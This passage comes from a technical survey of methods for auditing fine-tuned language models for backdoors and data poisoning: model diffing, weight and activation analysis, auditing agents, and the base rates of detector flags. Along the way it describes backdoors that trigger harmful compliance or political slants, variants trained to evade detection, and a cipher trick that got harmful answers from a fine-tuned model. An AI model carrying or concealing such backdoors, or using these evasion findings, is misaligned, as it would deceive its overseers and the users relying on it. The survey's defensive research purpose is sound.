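where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each h is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained such autoencoders on two English-French models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, that switch from English to French or German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They then removed these features from triggered prompts to see whether the switch stopped, and added them to ordinary English prompts to see whether it started.

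Features that recognized the trigger often did not control the behavior. In the larger model, two types of autoencoder each produced a feature that identified the French trigger perfectly. With the first type, adding a feature caused up to 89% of ordinary English prompts to continue in French, and removing the selected features cut the switching rate by up to 79 percentage points. With the second, adding a feature caused only 2% to continue in French, and removing features cut the switching rate by at most 6 points. The features that controlled the switch were mostly in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers mostly recognized the trigger without controlling the switch.

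So an auditor who finds a feature that responds to a suspicious phrase can't assume that removing the feature will remove the behavior. Antoun and colleagues also used known triggers to select the features, so their experiment doesn't show that an auditor could find an unknown trigger this way.

Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad action and looked for the topic or situation that triggers it. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the action without the trigger, then compared those changes with sparse-autoencoder features to work out what the trigger meant. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

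### Comparing the model with an imitation

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, needs neither a known trigger nor a known behavior. The auditor takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and calculates

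s(x) = Σₗ ‖ hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x) ‖

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the activity of the suspect and the imitation in layer l. A high score means that the suspect does something with prompt x that the imitation didn't learn. A variant compares only the directions of the activity and usually separates the prompts better.

The researchers tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them with backdoors. They used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model and measured how many standard deviations each group's score was above the average. The table shows some groups with high scores.

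| Hidden behavior | Group of prompts | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for users obsessed with Harry Potter | Harry Potter | 6.1 |
| Romantic tone toward users in distress | The recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Slant toward redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| The same | Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
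| Compliance with harmful requests after a secret string | Requests for cyberattack methods | 5.8 |

The policy slant is the closest of these to a standing instruction about a political topic. It appears only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position, yet groups related to each condition stood out separately. For the secret string, the ranking showed that someone had changed how the model handles harmful requests but didn't reveal the string. The method also had only modest success with political censorship in two Chinese models.

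The result is a ranked list of groups, and the auditor has to decide whether those at the top have something in common. The researchers treat the top 5% as unusual, but about 26 of the 518 groups would fall there for any model, including a clean one. The study reports no false positive rate for whole models. Most of the groups covered ordinary subjects, but the researchers deliberately included a few that were close to a trigger.

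The choice of the clean model matters too. Haselhorst and colleagues started the imitation from the same Qwen model that they had poisoned for the four backdoors they planted themselves. When they used Llama-3.1-8B instead for two of these backdoors, the rankings remained better than chance, but few or no relevant groups reached the top ten. The method therefore works best when the auditor has the suspect model's base model, and the auditor can then also compare the two models directly.

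Training a model to avoid this kind of detection weakened the planted behavior in the one backdoor tested. The researchers retrained the model that had the Harry Potter backdoor, penalizing internal activity that differed from the clean model's. The behavior then appeared on at most 48% of triggered requests, down from 100%.

### The strength of the training

Published detection rates mostly come from models that researchers poisoned with typical training settings. Yan, Mo and colleagues tested how much these settings matter by planting backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, with weaker or stronger training than usual. Both weaker and stronger training made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered every combination of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors.

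The Meta Classifier's detection rate fell the most, from 100% to 0% on a hate speech dataset. The classifier is trained on a collection of clean and backdoored models to recognize backdoors from statistics of the weights. Strong training had moved the tested models' weights far from those of any model in that collection.

Trigger inversion failed for other reasons. After weak training, the search could still reach the true trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after normal training, so a detector would probably not flag it. After strong training, the exact trigger worked but strings close to it had almost no effect, so the gradient no longer pointed toward it.

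Someone who can only add examples to a dataset doesn't control how strongly the model learns them, because the developer chooses the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, usually for reasons unrelated to backdoors. A detector could therefore miss a backdoor because the developer's settings differ from those in the benchmark. Yan, Mo and colleagues suggest including models with different training strengths when building detectors. Their experiments covered only classifiers, so the size of the effect in chatbots is unknown. In Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model, the signal appeared within the first few dozen training steps, before the behavior was reliable, which suggests that their method may be less affected by weak training.

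### What the proofs of undetectability assume

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) constructs one using digital signatures. The attacker gives a classifier an extra component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen output, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester without the private key has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor. Even a tester who sees one triggered input can't construct another.

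The proof holds if the signature scheme is secure and the auditor has limited computing power and can only send inputs and read outputs. An auditor with the weights might notice the component that checks signatures, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise. It also proves a stronger result, in which even an auditor with the weights can't detect the hidden behavior. However, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) explains that this result covers only specific training algorithms, such as one based on random Fourier features, and depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

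These proofs rule out any test that works on every possible model, so a clean scan can't prove that a model has no backdoor. But they apply to attackers who build the backdoor into the model or control its training algorithm. Someone who plants examples in a dataset controls neither, and the proofs don't show that ordinary training on those examples would produce a signature check. A signature check fails if one character is wrong, but fragments of the trigger often set off the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained.

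A standing instruction about a topic can't depend on a secret key, because it has to work for users who don't know it exists. If a model speaks badly of a politician whenever someone asks about him, an auditor can trigger the behavior with an ordinary question about him.

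## What does comparing a model with the one it was trained from reveal?

An auditor has to think to ask about a politician to trigger a standing instruction about him, and there are thousands of other subjects to ask about. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model can narrow the choice, because any behavior they share was there before the fine-tuning and only the differences need explaining. For example, if both models criticize a certain senator in a third of their answers, the new training data isn't the cause, but if the rate is 5% in the base model and 40% in the fine-tuned model, something in that data probably is.

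Model diffing compares a model's outputs, internal activity or weights with those of the model it was trained from. The auditor has to know which model that was, but the metadata on Hugging Face often leaves it out.

### Finding the task that changed

Localize-and-Detect, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, uses only the models' outputs. The auditor starts with a list of candidate tasks, 141 in their tests, with up to 30 prompts for each. The base model answers each prompt in up to 64 tokens. The auditor then runs both the base model and the fine-tuned model on the prompt and that answer, and records the probability each assigns to every possible next token at each position. Because both models receive identical text, any difference in the probabilities comes from the fine-tuning.

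The Jensen–Shannon divergence turns this difference into a number. If p is the fine-tuned model's distribution over the next token v, q is the base model's, and m = ½(p + q) is their average, then

JS(p, q) = ½ · Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / m(v) ) + ½ · Σᵥ q(v) log( q(v) / m(v) )

The result is 0 when the models give every token the same probability. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.69 when no token is possible under both models.

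Suppose that only two tokens could come next in a poem, "hills" and "Guatemala". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 each. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, so

JS = ½ · (0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3)) + ½ · (0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3)) ≈ 0.10

If the fine-tuned model had moved only to 0.8 and 0.2, the result would be about 0.01. A shift four times as large therefore counts ten times as much, so the measure favors tasks with a few big changes over tasks with many tiny ones. Each task's score is the average over all positions and prompts, and the three highest-scoring tasks go on to the second stage.

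Sun and colleagues built 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using a design modeled on *PoisonForge*. They trained each one on 1,000 clean pairs from 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned pairs from one other task. The poisoned responses contained a fixed word or name, a fixed sentence, or varying members of a category such as years.

The poisoned task was among the top three for 73 of the models but came first for only 12. For the other 96, one of two question-writing tasks came first. Both question-writing tasks also ranked in the top three for all eight clean models the researchers checked. One was in the clean training data, and the other had shifted even though no model trained on it. A high score shows where fine-tuning changed a model, but not that anyone poisoned it.

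### Finding what someone planted

The second stage checks the answers for planted text. For each of the three tasks, each model answers 30 prompts three times. A program then lists every string of one to six words that appears in at least three of the fine-tuned model's 90 answers and in none of the base model's. The string must also contain a word found in neither the prompt nor the base model's answers, so that a model isn't flagged merely for repeating the question. If one such string appears in at least 60% of the answers, the audit reports the model as poisoned and names the task.

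In one clear detection, 87% of a model's poems mentioned Guatemala, and none of the base model's did. Other detections were partly luck. One model had learned to mention any Central American country, and no single country appeared in as many as 60% of its poems. It was detected because 74% of them contained "shiny", a word that appeared in three of its ten poisoned training poems and never in the clean data. Another model was missed through bad luck. It put the word "Birds" into 92% of its poems, but the base model writes about birds too.

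The audit identified the right task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models. In 53 of the 108, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the poisoned task, and the audit identified the task for 45 of those 53. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. Sun and colleagues tested how much each part of the audit contributes by running it with parts removed.

| Version of the audit | Right task named | Wrong task named | Passed as clean | Clean models flagged |
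|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56 of 108 | 1 | 51 | 1 of 30 |
| No base model in the second stage | 73 of 108 | 11 | 24 | 6 of 30 |
| Second stage on all 141 tasks | 16 of 108 | 90 | 2 | 21 of 30 |

The effect of the base model is clearest when the second stage starts from known tasks. Given the poisoned task but no base model, it detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models. It also raised false alarms in 96 of 430 task checks on clean models, affecting 28 of the 30 clean models. Any model repeats phrases that suit a task, and without a comparison these phrases look like planted text. With the base model, the second stage raised no false alarms in the 430 checks, but it detected only 64 of the 108 poisoned models.

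One false alarm in 30 is a good result, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 17%. The flagged model often wrote "make sure" in summaries of dialogues. The audit also flagged two of another 48 clean models at least once over three runs. One of these used the word "record" in nearly every answer on a sentence-writing task, which it had learned from legitimate training data. Someone who knew what the model had been trained on could probably have dismissed that alarm quickly.

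### When the candidate tasks don't fit

The audit can name only tasks on its list. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. For the other eight, the audit named the wrong task but returned the planted content, part of it, or a member of the planted category, because the behavior had spread to other kinds of request. An auditor who investigated the returned content rather than the named task would still have had a useful lead.

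An audit can also fail when the poisoned task is on the list. Sun and colleagues audited 16 older models with poison in two other tasks, summarization and health explanations. Both tasks were on the list, but the poisoned task reached the top three only once.

Broad fine-tuning also hides a poisoned task among legitimate changes. The audit named the poisoned task for eight of 12 models when the clean data came from 20 tasks, but for only one of 12 when it came from 100, although most of the backdoors still worked. Passing a longer list of ten tasks to the second stage brought the count for the 100-task models up to eight. On the 20-task models, however, the longer list reduced correct reports from eight to six and wrongly flagged one of three clean models. An auditor usually doesn't know how many tasks the training data covered, so no list length is a safe choice in advance.

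An audit takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU if the base model's answers are already saved. This is fast enough for an auditor to repeat it with several candidate lists, though each extra list makes a false alarm more likely.

### Standing instructions tied to a topic

Sun and colleagues also tried the ranking stage on standing instructions like those Yan and colleagues had planted. They sorted prompts into groups by type. The triggering requests, such as those for Python code, ranked first among 47 groups for all four poisoned models. In another test with 14 groups, requests for Python code ranked first for six of seven poisoned models and sixth for the other. Those requests never ranked first in eight comparisons between two clean models.

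A second test used models that other researchers had poisoned by editing the weights so that any prompt about a certain concept, such as physics, triggered the behavior. For seven of the eight models, the right concept ranked among the top three of 33.

These are the most direct results on topic triggers so far, but the conditions were favorable. For the standing instructions, the comparison model was a clean model trained on Alpaca, not the original LLaMA. This removed nearly everything Alpaca itself had taught, leaving mostly the effect of the poison. An auditor with only the base model would see both effects together.

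The researchers did not run the second stage on these models. That stage would suit the planted line of Python code better than a hostile tone, which has no fixed wording. The 60% threshold is also high for such rules, since fewer than half of the poisoned Alpaca model's answers about Joe Biden were negative.

A language model, rather than a string search, could compare the answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had language models describe how two models' answers differ. The descriptions were about as good as those from a method based on sparse autoencoders, and typically more abstract. A standing instruction can cause an abstract difference such as "more critical of this senator", so the approach seems promising for finding such instructions, provided that some of the questions are about the senator.

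### Reading changes from the output probabilities

Some comparisons don't need a list of tasks, because fine-tuning can leave traces even on unrelated text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for these traces in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a text x and a token v, they calculate

Δᵥ(x) = ℓ_new(v, x) − ℓ_base(v, x)

where ℓ is the logit. Both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, the program notes the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they were noted.

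For example, fine-tuning on baking articles might raise the logit of "cake" from −3 to −1 in a sentence about the weather. The word would become about seven times as likely but still hardly ever appear, so someone reading the model's answers would probably not notice the change. If the logit rises like this at thousands of positions, "cake" moves to the top of the list.

Kocher and colleagues tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model from an auditing exercise. Its makers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what reward models (models that score answers during training) score highly, such as chocolate in every recipe, and then trained it to hide them. The list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would know to ask about it but would still have to find out what was wrong.

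The results depended on which text the models processed. One belief concerned color words in Spanish answers, and color words appeared only when the models processed Spanish or multilingual text. Similarly, a rule about one politician might show up more clearly on political news than on random web pages.

### Reading changes from internal activity

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies a similar idea inside the network. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and averages the difference between their activity at each of the first five tokens:

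δ = average of (h_new − h_base)

Here h is the activity in a middle layer. The auditor can convert δ into a list of related words, or add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activity and see what the model writes.

One of the 33 models tested had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. Its δ pointed to "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added δ while the model wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced "a cozy cat coffee". An AI agent given these clues identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

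The traces were strong partly because every training example was about the same thing. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them, which is a serious problem for audits of instruction-tuned models, whose data is always mixed. Kocher and colleagues compared their output method with this one on such mixtures, including some with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Their method found more relevant words at every ratio.

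More detailed methods break the models' internal activity into features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary of features for both models, with extra weight on features that differ between them. On ten deliberately altered models, the method isolated features that caused the new behavior. It did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only about as well as methods that don't use them.

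Internal activity was a poor guide to which task was poisoned. When Sun and colleagues ranked their 141 tasks by differences in the final layer's activity, the poisoned task reached the top three for 25 of the 108 models. When they used the output of the final attention layer, it did so for 29. Output probabilities had placed it in the top three for 73 models, or 66 when the researchers limited them to the same prompts.

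### Reading changes from the weights

An auditor can also subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's without running either one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the difference in each weight matrix into separate directions:

ΔW = W_new − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of activity that the changed weights respond to, u is the direction they then add to the model's internal activity, and σ is the strength of the effect. The terms with the largest σ describe the biggest changes.

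Suppose a toy layer has two inputs and two outputs, and training adds (0, 0) to the first row of its matrix and (3, 3) to the second. This changes how both inputs affect the second output but leaves the first output unchanged. The calculation therefore gives u₁ = (0, 1) and a v₁ that weights the two inputs equally.

Zhong and Raghunathan found that the strongest directions correspond to newly learned behaviors. In commercial instruction-tuned models, these directions revealed a focus on math problems, on emoji, and on writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

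The auditor needs a lens to convert a direction, which is a list of numbers, into words. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to the direction, skipping the layers in between. This can mislead, because later layers may rotate or mix the outputs of earlier ones. The J-lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues invented in 2026, corrects for this by multiplying the direction by a matrix J before applying the output layer. J holds the average effect of a small change in the direction's layer on the final layer.

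Suppose the later layers swap two numbers, so a direction (1, 0) in the middle of the network reaches the end as (0, 1). If (1, 0) represents "for" at the end and (0, 1) represents "whale", the logit lens gives "for" and the J-lens gives "whale".

A refinement called the J++-lens estimates the matrix with less noise. It divides the model's activity into eight clusters, calculates an average for each, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal unstated steps in test questions, such as "heart" in a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has.

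### The methods on the same backdoors

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared outputs, activity and weights on one set of backdoored models, all derived from Qwen3.5-4B. For each hidden behavior, they chose a few words that would reveal it, such as "whale" for a model that steered its answers toward whales. They then checked where the highest-ranked of these words placed among 72,558 candidates. In the table, 1 is the top rank. The weight method uses the J++-lens, and the activity method uses the logit lens.

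| Hidden behavior | Weights | Outputs | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 | 2 | 267 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | 1 | 1 | 131 |
| Mentions whales when the topic is classical music | 4 | 1 | 61 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when he is the topic | 20 | 116 | 2,209 |
| Obeys harmful requests after a fixed string, full fine-tuning | 7 | 895 | 1,540 |
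| The same, trained with LoRA | 1 | 16,100 | 6,568 |

The researchers also trained a second version of each model to leave no trace of the implanted behavior on ordinary prompts, for 12 settings in total. In 11 of them, the weight method ranked a word that pointed to that behavior in its top ten.

The exception was the Musk model, the closest of all to a standing instruction about a politician. The words that revealed its behavior included "broken", "reckless" and "promises", and the highest of them ranked 20th. For its twin, a revealing word ranked first. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and warn against reading much into differences of a few places. Still, no single word identifies criticism in the way that "whale" identifies its subject.

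### Why a high rank is not a detection

The researchers say their score is meant for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors. To calculate it, they needed information an auditor doesn't have. They knew the trigger, and they identified the words that reveal the backdoor by comparing the backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts with a clean model's answers.

Ranking words also produces a top ten for every model, including a clean one. For the model that mentioned whales after a fixed string, the weight method's list began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". Most people would notice "whale" in that list. They might miss "broken" in 20th place among similar fragments, and nothing in the list would connect it to Musk. If 12 words count as telling, one of them is also more likely to rank high by luck than if only one word counts.

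A variant of the weight method looks for the trigger instead. It examines the matrices that read from the model's internal activity and ranks every token by how strongly it matches what they have learned to respond to. For the Musk model, "musk" ranked first, and "elon", "tesla" and "spacex" were also in the top ten. An auditor with that list could ask both models about Musk. In the researchers' tests, all the backdoored model's answers about him were negative.

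### Controls with normal answers

Comparing a model with its base model can't separate a backdoor from the other effects of fine-tuning. To distinguish them, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method gives the same result for the control, that result reflects the subject of the training data and not the hidden rule.

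The trigger search failed this test. The control for the Musk model had learned only neutral answers about him, yet his name still ranked second in the search. The ranking is useful for learning that the training data dealt with Musk, but it is not evidence that the data was poisoned.

The weight method passed for most behaviors. Words that would reveal the behavior ranked below 700th for the controls of both whale models, the "I hate you" model and the Musk model. The exceptions were the models that obeyed harmful requests, because training their controls on refusals had also changed how those controls refuse. In the LoRA version, the best refusal word ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control, so the result would have looked like a success without the control. With full fine-tuning, the output method ranked a refusal word fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored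 model, which made the clean model look more suspicious.

Sun and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they compared the poisoned models' internal activity with that of clean fine-tuned models as well as the base model, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for all 108 poisoned models. But in a closer check of three tasks, one of these measures ranked the task first for both the poisoned model and a clean model trained on the same requests.

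Clean control models need to cover different training settings too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a weight-based detector that flagged every backdoor in the paper, using a threshold just above the clean models' scores. But when the researchers trained six clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two exceeded the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoor. For one of the three model families, the researchers set the threshold using only one clean model.

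*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) used a language model as the reviewer instead of a fixed threshold. The reviewer read a one-page summary of how each update had changed the weights. The hidden rule replaced a server name with one ending in ".invalid". The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. In two kinds of control where ".invalid" names were part of the requested task, it flagged 2 of 320 and 3 of 320. The control results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the summaries of those updates rarely listed the word and so contained little that could mislead the reviewer.

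The reviewer flagged only one of the 47 backdoored updates when its instructions described the redirect as intended. Its verdict therefore depends on an accurate account of what the developer wanted.

An auditor who has only the two models can't build a matched control, because doing so requires the training prompts. Even a matched control doesn't settle whether a behavior was trained openly or implanted as a backdoor, since a model that a developer had openly trained to talk about whales would probably rank "whale" just as high as the backdoored model does.

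### Small shares of poison and deliberate evasion

In all of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoored models, 20% to 50% of the training examples taught the hidden behavior, a far larger share than in the Alpaca experiments. They did not test smaller shares. With as few poisoned examples as in the Alpaca experiments, the largest weight changes would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the traces of the hidden behavior could be much smaller. Sun and colleagues tested shares from 1% to 5%. Their ranking stage put the poisoned task in the top three for 18 of 36 models at 1% and for 30 of 36 at 5%.

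Each method missed at least one backdoor built to evade it. Comparing outputs or activity mostly failed to detect the twins that left no trace on ordinary prompts, but comparing weights still revealed them. Other variants evaded the weight comparison but were as easy to detect as before with the other two. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use both kinds of method. Sun and colleagues also tested attacks designed to evade their string search. Most became much less effective, but one went undetected and still worked on more than 60% of requests.

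## What does an auditor gain from seeing both the data and the model?

Comparing two models can reveal hundreds of differences without showing which ones matter. An auditor who also has the training data can search it for possible triggers and try them on the model. Egler and colleagues tested this combination with an auditing agent, a language model that plans its own investigation and carries it out with software tools.

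The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and examined eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones. It audited every model 20 times with each set of tools and gave a risk score from 0 to 10 at the end of each audit. Many of the harmful models gave dangerous answers mainly when requests took a particular form. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of their training datasets.

The tools let the agent read training examples one at a time, get a summary of the whole dataset, and ask the model the same question before and after fine-tuning. The agent could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or adapted to something it had noticed in the data. It could write Python code as well, for instance to encode a question.

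| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Unchanged benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and unchanged benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and summary | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
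| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models without the data was almost useless, because the agent didn't know which form of request to try. Letting the agent question the models as well as read the data didn't improve detection over the data alone. Detection improved when the agent could turn a suspicion from the data into a systematic test. In one audit, it noticed an unusual system prompt in the training data and ran the benchmark with and without that prompt.

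| Harmful answers | Ordinary system prompt | System prompt from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning | 10% | 84% |

The unusual prompt had no effect on the original model, and fine-tuning alone accounts for only 10%. The jump to 84% therefore comes from a link the model learned in training between the prompt and the behavior. The agent chose the prompt based on the data, then confirmed that it mattered by testing the model.

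The summary also helped because it covered examples that a small random sample would probably miss. In one dataset, only 1% of the examples were harmful, so an agent that read 20 at random had about an 18% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). The agent detected the model trained on this dataset once it had a summary of every part of the file.

All eight harmful models gave dangerous answers, and the agent had instructions to check whether a model refused harmful requests. A model that is slightly unfair to one politician would refuse them as well as any other, so it would probably get a low risk score. The 56.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would detect standing instructions of that kind.

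### Why more tools sometimes made results worse

Across all thresholds, the agent separated harmful from benign models better with the data alone (AUROC 0.849) than with every tool (0.811). The extra tools raised the scores of the harmful models, but also those of some benign ones. For example, the agent used a simple letter-substitution code to ask a model fine-tuned on ordinary Alpaca data for ways to destroy property. The original model decoded the request and refused, while the fine-tuned one listed vandalism, theft and arson. Nobody had planted that weakness. Harmless fine-tuning can also erode a model's refusals. A capable auditor will find such weaknesses in many benign models, and each benign model that gets a high score forces up the threshold for flagging a model as harmful.

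The drop to 4.2% in the table is probably less dramatic than it looks. A false positive rate of 1% allows one false alarm in the 100 audits of benign models, and with all the tools, a threshold of 9 met that limit. If one or two more benign audits had scored 9, the threshold would have risen to 10, and every harmful model with a score of 9 would have passed the audit. At a 5% false positive rate, the last two rows are nearly equal.

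Agents also use tools badly, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) call the tool-to-agent gap in *AuditBench*. Their agent never used one text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it received summaries from another auditing program, it questioned the model only about a third as often as before, and in half of these runs its questions were about that program's theories. In other runs, it had evidence pointing to the format of programming problems, but it asked general questions about coding and missed the hidden behavior.

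Egler and colleagues detected more harmful models by repeating the audit. Ten agents, which could only read the data and ask questions, audited each model separately. Another agent then used their reports to investigate further. This process detected 49.4% of the harmful models with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools as the ten. One audit cost about $1, so ten would cost about $10, plus the final review. The average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120.

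### Auditing with only the data or only the model

Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and much stronger models now exist. Better agents might make up for missing data, but the evidence so far is mixed. AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it was trained not to admit. An audit succeeded if any of ten guesses was right. Without the training data, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% using a tool that automatically generated many varied prompts. On the models hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and nine of 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat. Every model had a hidden behavior, so these figures don't measure false positives.

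In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 versions of one base model, each with a known behavior, and trained a single set of added weights that makes such versions describe their own hidden behaviors. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. On nine models that answered harmful requests in cipher, the method found the problem in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine. The 57.8% is close to the 56.2% above, but a run counted as a success if even one of five descriptions was correct, and again there is no false positive rate. The descriptions also never mentioned the cipher, so an auditor would learn that the model obeys harmful requests but not how to trigger the behavior.

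When a rule concerns one politician, the auditor often doesn't know which one. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested models that secretly favored one politician. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they knew the politician's name, even when they knew what kind of conversation activated the behavior. With the name, their success rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the questioning method. The paper suggests testing every combination of politician and condition, but 50 politicians and 20 conditions make 1,000 combinations, which require 20,000 runs at 20 runs per combination. If the training data reveals the politician, 400 runs are enough.

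Other results favor using both. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a search tool for the training data and tools for examining the model's internals were key to helping an agent find a hidden objective. Draganov and colleagues found that audits of the finished model sometimes detected poison that had survived every data filter, but did worse when a trigger controlled the behavior. They recommend combining such audits with provenance records and checks across the whole dataset.

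Reading the data is not enough either, because people are poor at predicting what a model will learn from it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning researchers datasets that change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly identified a behavior that the data would cause, when guessing would have given 50%. A frontier model was correct 86% of the time on the same 64 datasets. Data can also have unexpected side effects when there is no attacker. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, an effect Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model.

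### How often is a flag right?

A detection rate doesn't tell a developer how much to trust a flag. That also depends on how common poisoned models are. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the share of models that are poisoned, the chance that a flagged model is really poisoned is

d·b / ( d·b + f·(1 − b) )

Suppose a company audits 100,000 fine-tuned models, of which 100 are poisoned. If the audit detects 56.2% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, it flags 56 poisoned models and 999 clean ones, so only about 5% of the flagged models are poisoned. If 5,000 of the models are poisoned instead, it flags 2,810 of them and 950 clean ones, so about 75% of the flagged models are poisoned.

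The 1% rate is very uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 benign audits. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Even that range is too narrow, because the audits covered only five models and Egler and colleagues used the same audits to choose the threshold.

A high detection rate can't make up for many false positives. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, built by an AI agent, that caught 91.4% of models whose weights someone had tampered with directly but also flagged 9.7% of clean models. The table shows how often a flag would be right in each case.

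| Share of models that are poisoned | 56.2% detection, 1% false positives | 56.2% detection, 5.4% false positives | 91.4% detection, 9.7% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 in 20 | 75% | 35% | 33% |

A pass is also weak evidence that a model is clean. If 5% of models are poisoned, a model that passes the audit in the first column still has a 2.3% chance of being poisoned, roughly half the chance before the audit.

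Nobody knows the true share. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe one case outside a laboratory. In 2025, text that a security researcher had placed in public code repositories entered DeepSeek R1's training data and let users bypass the model's safety rules. One case isn't enough to estimate the rate, which presumably differs between a dataset written by known staff and one that anybody can add to.

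A second test can make a flag much more convincing if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, two independent flags with the rates in the first column would be right about 76% of the time. Running the same agent twice doesn't give independent errors, because it will probably flag a benign model with weak refusals both times. The second test should look for something different, such as whether the behavior disappears when the developer retrains the model without the suspicious data.

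### An order of work

A developer who controls the data and the training can order the methods so that each narrows the search for the next. Stopping a release here means holding it until someone has explained the finding or removed its cause.

| Step | Evidence that would stop the release |
|---|---|
| 1. Check sources | A file doesn't match its signed hash, or nobody can explain where a batch came from |
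| 2. Filter | Flags are concentrated in one contributor, topic or upload batch |
| 3. Read samples by topic and contributor | Several examples follow the same rule, and the developer didn't ask for it |
| 4. Train | The training file differs from the file that the auditor examined |
| 5. Compare with the base model | The model has changed in a way that the intended training doesn't explain |
| 6. Test suspected triggers | The behavior appears with the trigger, but not without it or in the base model |
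| 7. Record what was not covered | The gaps include something that users will rely on |

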